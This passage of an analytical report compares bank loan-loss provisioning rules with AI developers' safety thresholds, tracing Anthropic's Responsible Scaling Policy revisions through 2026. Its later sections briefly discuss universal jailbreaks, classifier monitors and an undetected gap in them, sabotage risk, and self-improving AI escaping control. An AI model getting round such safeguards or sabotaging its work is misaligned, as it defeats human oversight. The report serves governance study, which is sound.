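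Because US banks adopted CECL at different times, Chen and colleagues could make a similar comparison there, though without matching loans to the same borrower. They followed 305 bank holding companies from 2018 to early 2021. About half adopted CECL in the first quarter of 2020, and the rest, mostly privately held, were still using the old rule when the study ended.

In the second quarter of 2020, when the recession hit, CECL banks' provisions rose by an extra 0.1% to 0.2% of their loans. Their loan growth fell behind other banks' by 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points, a large gap given that average growth in the sample was 1.6% a quarter. The 2.3-point figure comes from 36 pairs of similar listed banks, all with less than $10 billion in assets, so the gap is not due only to the giant banks that used CECL.

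In the published version of the study, Chen, Dou and colleagues (2025) report that banks with little regulatory capital cut lending more and that business loans accounted for most of the fall. They also report that counties where CECL banks had a larger market share saw bigger increases in unemployment and slower recoveries. In estimates they presented in 2024, a county served only by CECL banks would have had an unemployment rate about 0.7 percentage points higher in May 2020 than a county with none, and about 0.2 points higher by December.

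American regulators let banks exclude roughly the whole effect of CECL from their regulatory capital for the first two years. This weakens the explanation, because the higher provisions should not have pushed banks towards the minimum straight away. Banks may have looked beyond the relief period, since many of their loans would outlast it, or they may have cared about reported profits. Alternatively, CECL banks may have differed from the others in some way the study did not capture.

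Yang (2025), in *How Does Loan Loss Accounting Influence Bank Lending*, found that making provisions earlier tied up more capital and made banks less willing to lend, which supports the view that the cost of new loans matters. Chen and Huang report that Yang also found that banks sold more of their loans after making them. Granja and Nagel (2025) found that interest rates on consumer loans rose.

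Other researchers found little or no effect. Canals-Cerdá cites Loudis and colleagues (2021), who found no significant direct effect of CECL on lending during the pandemic, and Gee and colleagues (2025), who found no significant shift in the supply of credit. The American evidence is hard to interpret because the recession was short and the government response was large. For example, the Paycheck Protection Program funded emergency business loans made through banks, so a bank's total lending in those months partly reflected how many of these loans it processed.

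### Better information about borrowers

A bank that has to forecast losses on every loan must learn more about its borrowers. Kim and colleagues (2023) studied American bank holding companies from 2017 to 2021 and found that CECL led banks to gather better information and to screen and monitor borrowers more effectively, and that fewer of their loans defaulted. The improvement was greater at banks that could afford to invest in technology and staff.

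Expected-loss provisions may also give investors more information about a bank's risk. López-Espinosa, Ormazabal and Sakasai found this in a 2021 study of 293 banks, with the greatest advantage when credit conditions were getting worse. They found no sign of added earnings management, but they did find that banks under the new rule raised provisions and reduced credit as conditions worsened.

These benefits complicate the case against the new rules, because a fall in lending does not always hurt the economy. If a bank turns down a company that would have failed anyway, the bank and its depositors are better off. The lower default rates in China suggest that some of the lost loans would have gone to such companies. The fall in revenue at companies that depended on expected-loss banks suggests that other loans would have kept viable businesses going. Neither study shows how many loans fell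 into each group.

### The 2021 verdict and later evidence

*The procyclicality of loan loss provisions*, a May 2021 review by Basel Committee researchers, concluded that it was "too early for a sound statement" on whether the new expected-loss rules would make banking more or less procyclical. The review covered more than ninety papers, but only five compared the procyclicality of the new and old rules. Two found the new rules more procyclical and three found them less so. All five were still working papers and relied on simulations, and none examined the effects on the wider economy.

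Later research has filled some of these gaps with data on what banks did under the new rules, including comparisons of loans to the same borrower and estimates of the effects on companies and jobs. Bhojraj and colleagues have also tested the foresight that the earlier simulations had to assume. Given this evidence, expected-loss rules more likely than not deepened the fall in lending at the banks that used them in 2020.

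It is still uncertain how much expected-loss rules affected whole economies. The estimated effects on individual Chinese loans are small, the American estimates come largely from a single quarter, and some studies find no effect. Behn and Couaillier also found that European banks using IFRS 9 still made most of their provisions around the time of default, which suggests that fears about the rules may be exaggerated.

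The pandemic was also an unusual test of a reform that regulators had designed for credit booms. Banks had no chance to build provisions before the virus hit, whereas they might before a housing bubble bursts. But bankers who expect a boom to continue could miss a bubble too, and no large economy has yet gone through an ordinary credit bust under the new rules.

### How authorities softened the rules in 2020

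In March 2020, authorities changed how the new rules applied, within weeks of the first lockdowns in Europe and the United States and before this research was available.

In the United States, the CARES Act, the relief law of 27 March, let banks postpone CECL. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 36 listed banks postponed it and 146 adopted it on schedule. Bank regulators also gave banks five years instead of three to phase in CECL's effect on their regulatory capital, and almost none of that effect counted in the first two years.

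European authorities kept IFRS 9 in force but advised banks on how to apply it. On 20 March, the ECB (2020) urged banks to avoid excessive procyclical effects and to give more weight to long-run historical averages where they could not forecast reliably. It also told them that a payment holiday did not automatically mean a borrower's credit had deteriorated, so they need not move such a loan to stage 2. This is sensible, because a bank learns little about any one borrower from a holiday offered to everyone. But a deferred payment is not late, so banks could no longer rely on the 30-day backstop to identify the borrowers in real trouble.

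The ECB also advised banks to use transitional rules that delayed the effect of higher provisions on their capital. It relaxed other capital requirements by €120 billion and estimated that the freed capital could absorb losses or finance up to €1.8 trillion of lending.

Each of these measures weakened a rule as soon as it became expensive to follow. There was a good case for doing so, because the recession did not result from careless lending, the banks' models had no data on anything like it, and most of the losses they predicted did not occur. A rule that forced banks to cut lending because of these forecasts would have done harm for little benefit.

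Relief can leave banks weaker in later recessions, because a bank that expects the authorities to relax the rule in every severe recession has less reason to build up spare capital beforehand. If many banks do this, they enter the next recession with less capital, and the authorities have even less choice about granting relief. A trigger that everyone expects the authorities to suspend gives little protection in an emergency, although it may still influence behaviour in milder conditions.

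The measures also differed in how much information they preserved. A bank that postponed CECL did not have to publish a lifetime estimate of its losses. European banks still published estimates, but the official advice pushed those estimates towards the historical average. Delaying the effect on capital preserved the most information, because banks still had to report their expected losses to investors. Drafters of an AI trigger could follow this last approach. If a government waives a required delay for an urgent release, it can still require the developer to finish and publish the risk assessment.

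A releasable buffer is a suspension that the regulator plans in advance. The bank builds up the capital before a crisis, and everyone already knows the terms on which the bank may use it. Abad and colleagues find that this also has a cost, but banks and borrowers pay part of it in good years, when they can better afford it.

### Discretion softens the blow but hides the risk

Banks can also soften the rule themselves. In the opening example, moving a fifth of the loans to stage 2 would leave the bank with 0.31 million euros of headroom. If its managers decide that the increase in risk is temporary and leave every loan in stage 1, the bank keeps 1.2 million and can continue lending. The German banks that Bischof and colleagues studied made similar choices before any crisis, which would have made a later cliff smaller.

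Behn and Couaillier's warning about such flexibility applies here. If the recession is short, as in 2020, the managers avoid an unnecessary cut in lending, but if it is long, the bank faces its losses with nearly 0.9 million euros less in provisions.

Hiding the risk can also reduce lending by making investors wary. *The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* cites evidence that, under the old rule, discretion over provisions made banks' accounts harder to interpret and weakened investors' confidence, especially in downturns. Investors who cannot tell strong banks from weak ones may demand higher returns from all of them, which raises banks' funding costs and leads them to lend less or charge borrowers more. Discretion that protects a single bank may therefore worsen the recession if every bank uses it.

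The overlays that banks added during the pandemic made accounts harder to interpret in this way. An outsider who saw a bank's provisions rise in 2020 could not easily tell whether its borrowers were in trouble, its model had failed or its managers were nervous. Canals-Cerdá considers the reliance on overlays a weakness because it grows when people most need to trust the figures, and cites Bonaldi and colleagues (2023), who found more noise and more reporting bias in the accounts of banks that had adopted CECL.

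Regulators can ease this trade-off by separating loss estimates from capital, as the SEC recommended in 1999, and making the capital requirement flexible rather than the estimate. The bank then reports the losses it expects, and the regulator decides how quickly they must limit its lending. This works only if the estimate is honest, and managers still have reasons to distort it. Spain had already tried to avoid that problem by having its central bank set part of each bank's reserves by formula.

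## Spain's formula for building reserves in good times

In July 2000, the Bank of Spain, which supervises the country's banks, began using a formula to set part of their provisions. Banks still made specific provisions for loans that had already gone bad, much as an incurred-loss rule would require. They also made a general provision, adding to a reserve when losses were below their long-run average and drawing on it when losses were above. The system became known as dynamic provisioning, and it made almost no use of a bank's own forecasts.

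Spain acted then because of the euro. Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero (2012) report in *Dynamic provisioning* that real long-term interest rates in Spain fell from 4–5% to around zero after monetary union, while credit grew by more than 15% a year and house prices by about 10%. Spain could no longer raise interest rates, because the European Central Bank set them for the whole euro area. The Bank of Spain wanted to make new lending more costly for banks and to protect them from the losses that tend to follow a boom. Unlike American supervisors, who could only write letters about SunTrust's reserves, it had the authority to write banks' accounting rules.

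### The formula

Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, give the version that applied from 2005. In simplified form it is:

general provision = α × ΔC + β × C − S

C is the bank's total loans at the end of the period, ΔC is the change in that total over the period, and S is the bank's specific provisions. α is the average share of loans that banks lost over a full credit cycle, so the first term covers losses that are probably present in new loans but not yet visible. β is the average ratio of specific provisions to loans, so β × C is the amount of specific provisions in a typical year. The Bank of Spain estimated α and β from records of individual loans between 1986 and 1998. It set separate values for six classes of loan. Both were zero for government debt, and they were highest for credit cards and overdrafts, at 2.5% for α and 1.64% for β.

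Suppose the example bank lends only to companies in the medium-risk class, where α is 1.8% and β is 0.65%. It has already built a general reserve of 1.4 million euros. In a boom year, its loans grow from 90 to 100 million euros and few borrowers fail. In each of the next two years, which are bad, its loans don't grow and it makes 2 million euros of specific provisions.

| Millions of euros | Boom year | First bad year | Second bad year |
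|---|---|---|---|
| Specific provisions (S) | 0.15 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| α × ΔC | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| β × C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| General provision under the formula | +0.68 | −1.35 | −1.35 |
| General provision the reserve allows | +0.68 | −1.35 | −0.73 |
| Total deducted from profit | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.27 |
| General reserve at the end of the year | 2.08 | 0.73 | 0 |

In the first bad year, the bank takes 1.35 million from the reserve and deducts only 0.65 million from profit. Without the reserve, it would deduct the full 2 million, which equals its entire headroom. By the second bad year, the reserve is too small to cover the full amount the formula requires.

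The Bank of Spain also required the reserve to stay between 33% and 125% of α × C. For this bank, the maximum was 2.25 million euros and the minimum was about 0.59 million, which would have left only 0.14 million to use in the second bad year. The Bank of Spain lowered the minimum to 10% at the end of 2008 and a year later to zero, which is the minimum used in the table.

The formula also removes most of the reward for hiding bad loans. Total provisions are the sum of the specific and general provisions, so S cancels out and leaves α × ΔC + β × C. If a manager delays recognizing 100,000 euros of losses, the general provision rises by the same amount and profit does not change. Delay raises profit only when the reserve is full or empty.

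A bank could still reduce its provision through how it classified a loan. The α was 1.5% for a mortgage of more than 80% of the home's value and 0.6% for a smaller one, so a generous valuation of the home could move a mortgage into the lower category.

### Two banks, one borrower

In the one study that Basel Committee researchers thought had separated the supply of loans from demand, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, made use of the fact that the formula required much more of some banks than of others, depending on the kinds of loans they held. They compared lending to the same company by differently affected banks, before and after each of several changes:

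- the introduction of the formula in the third quarter of 2000
- a reform in early 2005 that slightly loosened the requirement for most banks
- the reductions in the minimum reserve in 2008 and 2009
- a one-off increase in 2012 in provisions on loans to builders and property companies

*The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* also compared banks that entered the 2008 crisis with large general reserves to banks that entered it with small ones. The data covered more than 175 banks and 100,000 companies from 1999 to 2013.

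In 2000, banks that had to set aside larger reserves cut their credit to the same company by more than other banks did. The companies were barely affected because they borrowed elsewhere. After three quarters, their total credit had not discernibly fallen. An earlier version of the study, by Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), found no effect on companies' assets, employment or survival.

The formula changed who received credit. An earlier version of the article reports that banks cut lending less to heavily indebted companies. The published article reports that lenders outside the rule, or less affected by it, changed the mix of credit in ways related to risk and to avoiding regulation. The formula may have contributed because it placed most companies in a single class, so a bank made the same general provision for a sound company as for a shaky one that paid more interest.

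In the crisis, a reserve buffer one percentage point bigger raised credit to companies by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. Companies that lost credit at one bank could no longer easily borrow from another. The earlier version found that banks accepted far fewer applications from new borrowers than in good times, but that one percentage point more in reserves raised the chance of acceptance by 9.4 points. However, banks with larger reserves asked for more collateral and made shorter loans.

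One percentage point is a lot, since the whole banking system's general reserve was only 1.1% of loans at the end of 2007. The size of the effect on jobs is also less certain than its direction. The paper's earlier version, with data up to 2010, estimated the effect at 2.7 points, less than half the published figure. Two of the four economists worked at the Bank of Spain, which had designed the system, but their method of comparing loans to the same company is strong regardless of who uses it.

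The Basel Committee researchers report that the study found a large, unexpected provision required at the height of the downturn could instead reduce lending and harm borrowers. Amado, Burga and Gutierrez (2024), in *The Trade Channel of Bank Regulations*, studied a one-off increase of this kind and found that importers and exporters that relied on the most affected banks lost credit and then traded less. These results support the idea that banks should set money aside before a downturn.

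### A reserve too small for the crash

Spain's general reserve peaked at 25.8 billion euros at the end of 2007 and fell to 3.3 billion by the end of 2012. Over those five years, banks made specific provisions of 188 billion euros, so the peak reserve covered 13.7% of them.

Fernández de Lis helped write the Bank of Spain's early simulations of the system, and the 2012 paper compares them with what happened. The simulations assumed a four-year boom in which credit grew by 13% a year, followed by four years of 6% growth. The actual boom lasted eight years, with credit growing by an average of 16% a year, and growth during the crisis averaged about 1%. A formula based on average past losses protects banks against an average recession, and this downturn in credit was more severe than the simulations assumed.

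The maximum also stopped the reserve from keeping up with risk. According to Trucharte and Saurina's figures, loans that carried some risk under the formula grew by 78% between the end of 2004 and the end of 2007, while the reserve grew by 73%. The reserve therefore stayed at about 1.5% of those loans through the most reckless years of the boom. By the end of 2007, many commercial banks were at or near the maximum.

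The Bank of Spain had lowered this maximum in the reform that took effect in 2005. Reserves looked excessive at the time, international accounting bodies disliked them, and Spanish banks complained that their foreign competitors did not have to build them. Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero call the reform a "lack of faith" in the system. Lowering the minimum reserve in the crisis was easier to justify, because banks were supposed to use the reserves then.

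The formula did little to slow lending, although general provisions equaled 15% to 20% of banks' pre-provision profits during the boom. Credit growth reached nearly 25% in 2006. For a mortgage of 200,000 euros on less than 80% of a home's value, the formula required a bank to set aside at most about 1,400 euros in the first year, which would not deter a bank that expected house prices to keep rising. Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero conclude that the system helped banks absorb losses but did not restrain lending.

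Banks also could not use the buffer quite as its designers had planned. Investors had not worried about Spanish banks' capital in the boom, but they demanded more of it in the crisis. Total provisions therefore rose steeply in the bad years, although the simulations had shown them staying roughly level as a share of loans.

### Did the reserve mislead investors?

Accountants objected that the formula made profits look too low in the boom and too high in the crisis. The formula also conflicted with IAS 39, the incurred-loss rule that listed Spanish banking groups had to follow from 2005. The SEC had objected to SunTrust's reserves on similar grounds.

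Cervera, Giner and Mora (2025), in *La contabilidad de los bancos como herramienta de estabilidad financiera*, tested this by removing the general provision from the reported results of 26 banks and 31 savings banks between 2001 and 2011. Without it, the median institution's pre-tax result in 2009 would have been about 45% lower, and 25 of the profits reported from 2008 onwards would have been losses. Savings banks, which regional politicians often influenced, reported 18 of those 25 profits and later received most of the public rescue money. Cervera and colleagues argue that the smoother profits made them look stable and probably delayed action. They assume that banks would have made the same loans without the formula, which they concede may not be true.

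Defenders of the system reply that the accountants' idea of profit is wrong. BBVA Research, part of a large Spanish bank, argued that a bank should set money aside for expected losses from the day it makes a loan, because those losses exist from that day and the bank already charges for them in the interest rate. The accounting standards IFRS 9 and CECL now reflect part of this argument by requiring a provision on every new loan.

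They also point out that readers could undo the smoothing, because the Bank of Spain required banks to publish the general provision every quarter. This was not always easy in practice. Cervera and colleagues had to drop 32 of their 89 institutions because those institutions did not give the figure in their annual accounts. Better disclosure would have resolved much of the objection without changing the reserve.

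On the reserve's size, Trucharte and Saurina, who also worked at the Bank of Spain, reply that provisions are meant only to cover expected losses, and that the unexpected losses, which capital has to cover, are four or five times as large. They estimate that the weakest banks' general reserves saved taxpayers about 7 billion euros in rescue costs. The estimate assumes that the banks would otherwise have paid out or lost the money, which is plausible in a boom but impossible to check.

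Fillat and Montoriol-Garriga (2010) found a similar result when they simulated the Spanish approach for 13 large American banks that had received government support in the crisis. Several of the banks would not have needed the support. But the reserve would have been too small for the banking system as a whole by the end of 2009, and the simulation did not account for any change in the banks' lending.

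### Reserves without a trigger

Spain's formula adjusted the reserve continuously, so nobody had to declare that a boom or a crisis had begun. Peru's rule instead switches on and off. It raises provisions when, for example, average economic growth over the previous 30 months rises above 5%. A 30-month average reacts slowly, and the rule was active from November 2008 to September 2009, during the worst of the global crisis.

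The Bank of Spain abolished its formula in 2016, before IFRS 9 took effect, and now pursues a similar aim through a releasable capital buffer. Funcas' *Countercyclical capital in Spanish banks* (2024) reports that the Bank set this buffer at 1% for normal times. Under the formula, banks built up nearly 26 billion euros of reserves before any warning sign obliged them to act, and no bank could reduce its share by making a more optimistic forecast. Banks could still lobby the supervisor that set the formula, and the 2005 reform gave them part of what they wanted. The method also relied on Spain's long record of loan losses, and no comparable record exists yet for advanced AI.

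## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

An AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework, whereas Spanish banks that disliked the Bank of Spain's formula had to lobby their supervisor to change it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

### The parts of a threshold

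A capability threshold begins with a description of a dangerous ability. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Another covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI.

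Earlier versions of the policy tied thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Models improve between tests, so the 2023 policy also required a margin. Anthropic was to test again whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. A model that passed was supposed to need at least a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the threshold, so it should not have been able to cross it before the next test.

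Anthropic could not show that it had this margin. Its web page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company's methods could not predict it with confidence. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This last lapse is the most worrying because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

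In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of future progress and lengthened the testing interval to six months. It had reasons for both changes, since a rushed test or an invented margin gives false assurance, but it had missed two requirements before relaxing them. The same revision made the standard of proof stricter by requiring Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance.

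Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

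Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before any model needed them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Anthropic's most recent model, did not require them, but that the company saw a growing risk that one of its next models would.

That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. The company's tests ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, for Opus 4. They also ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day. The tests were inconclusive on whether Opus 4 had passed the weapons threshold, and Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

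Anthropic gave practical reasons for turning on the safeguards before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities take longer to interpret as a model approaches a threshold, so waiting for a clear result would have delayed the release. Acting early also let the company learn how the safeguards worked in practice and make them less of a nuisance to users.

The safeguards had two purposes. The first, covered by the deployment standard, was to stop people from using the model to build weapons. The standard mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer most questions in a forbidden field. Anthropic used classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones as they happen. It also used more powerful classifiers to detect jailbreaks afterwards. Some users could get access without these restrictions, since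 a vaccine researcher, for example, may need answers that the classifiers would block.

The security standard was meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security standard covered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company reasoned that the weapons threshold concerns many people having access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. That is plausible, but the timing was convenient, because the company would soon have to meet the standard for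 the first time.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed a gap in the classifiers it used as deployment safeguards, after failing to notice it for eleven months. Anthropic also retroactively raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk, though not above "low". A developer that acts promptly at a threshold can still leave people exposed if nobody checks that the safeguards work.

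### What "cannot rule out" requires

Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model has passed a threshold. If the rule requires 95% confidence that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If the rule requires 95% confidence that the model is not dangerous, the developer must add stronger ones. The two rules require different safeguards whenever the chance is between 5% and 95%, as it is likely to be for models near a threshold.

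For biological weapons, acting before there is proof of danger is easier to defend than waiting for it. If Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections unnecessarily, it inconveniences some legitimate users and spends money on security, whereas waiting for proof could mean waiting until there is an attack. OpenAI has used a similar standard for its own models.

The 30-day backstop in IFRS 9 also reverses the burden of proof, but it depends on a date that an auditor can check. There is no such test for whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold, so the developer decides how much doubt to accept.

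The standard is also harder to keep when the required action is expensive or the doubt never goes away. By February 2026 Anthropic had this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the one the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

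### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0 removed the commitment and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. The stricter requirements for more dangerous models are now mostly recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

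| Part of the policy | 2023 | October 2024 to 2025 | February 2026 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between full assessments | Three months | Six months | Six months between Risk Reports |
| Margin below a threshold | Sixfold buffer | Informal estimate of future progress | No set figure |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Do not train or deploy | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

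Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of document. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, the company describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Frontier Safety Roadmaps list public goals for safety work, which the company says are not hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that meets the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker.

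Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it was uncertain about Opus 4, but under these promises it may continue if it is uncertain about its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason is that risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing specific safeguards for future models was too rigid.

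The argument is serious, and it would apply to any voluntary commitment that competitors do not share. But Anthropic is one of the leading developers, so its speed affects how fast its rivals feel they must go. The newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which then gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

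Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected instead that the policy had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing models, which criminals have used for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. A capability threshold for biological weapons does not address such harms.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.0, a model would meet the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

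The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI abilities improving twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of gains into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by nine. Meeting the threshold therefore requires multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

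The July revision also settled a disputed case by specifying that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress far faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic said that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after it revised the definition. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. No method of measuring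 AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its findings on Anthropic's progress up to October that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

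Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days. On 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had done so. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

The threshold therefore worked partly like an expected-loss rule. As Zinner points out, by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is already finished, so a developer that waits for the tests will act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a test result, and Anthropic did not publish which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

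Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its plan for this point includes doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI systems to search the logs for threats, and running further tests of whether its models have dangerous goals. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

### The November statement and Amodei's proposals

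On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a broad group of public figures signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) links Verdon to a movement that wants faster AI development. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could agree that Anthropic's image did not match its conduct.

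Anthropic did weaken its pledges, at least the commitment to pause. But it announced and explained the February rewrite, so "quietly" is a less fair description of that change than of some earlier ones. In March 2025, for example, the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic disclosed this in the policy's change log, but in the summary on its website it mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

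Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's record in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November. He argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, because rivals copy whatever helps it recruit staff. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but maintains that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety.

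The essay proposes a law with five elements:

- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people
- control over the pace of the most advanced AI

Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposed law would require every developer to follow the same limits, which would address the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for the February rewrite.

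Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But the pause does not cover development, and it is not among the measures that the policy lists for the threshold Anthropic had just met. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also choose to end it.

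### Outside checks on the developer

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, but only 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that combined the group's best practices would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect standards that no AI developer could meet.

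All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the whole industry, according to the study. The grades involve subjective judgment and cover written commitments, not conduct. They also predate version 3.0, so Anthropic's 34% includes credit for a policy it has since replaced.

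METR's reviews go further because they examine how Anthropic applied its policy. The first (METR, 2026) covered the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a small survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later tests had shown that the model could not do such research.

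For the second round, METR had access to extensive private data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request outside reviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

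Comparing lenders exposed flattering ratings at German banks, but a similar comparison isn't possible for Anthropic, which has made only a few threshold decisions about models that no other company has tested as closely. Those decisions do not look like a simple case of hiding bad news, because the company twice acted at a threshold without waiting for proof, with Opus 4 in 2025 and with automated research in 2026. In the first case the safeguards were ready, and in the second the policy no longer required a pause.

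The rules themselves are more troubling because Anthropic's board can amend them whenever a requirement becomes too burdensome. A bank under IFRS 9 can shade its estimates but cannot rewrite the standard, and when banks needed relief in 2020, public authorities had to grant it openly. Each change to Anthropic's policy had a plausible explanation, and none proves bad faith. But anyone who relied on the 2023 promise to pause lost that assurance less than nine months before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

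Legal penalties alone may not solve this. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Such a penalty can protect people only if someone other than the developer sets the minimum a framework must contain.

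## OpenAI in summer 2026: an incident and a threshold in the same weeks

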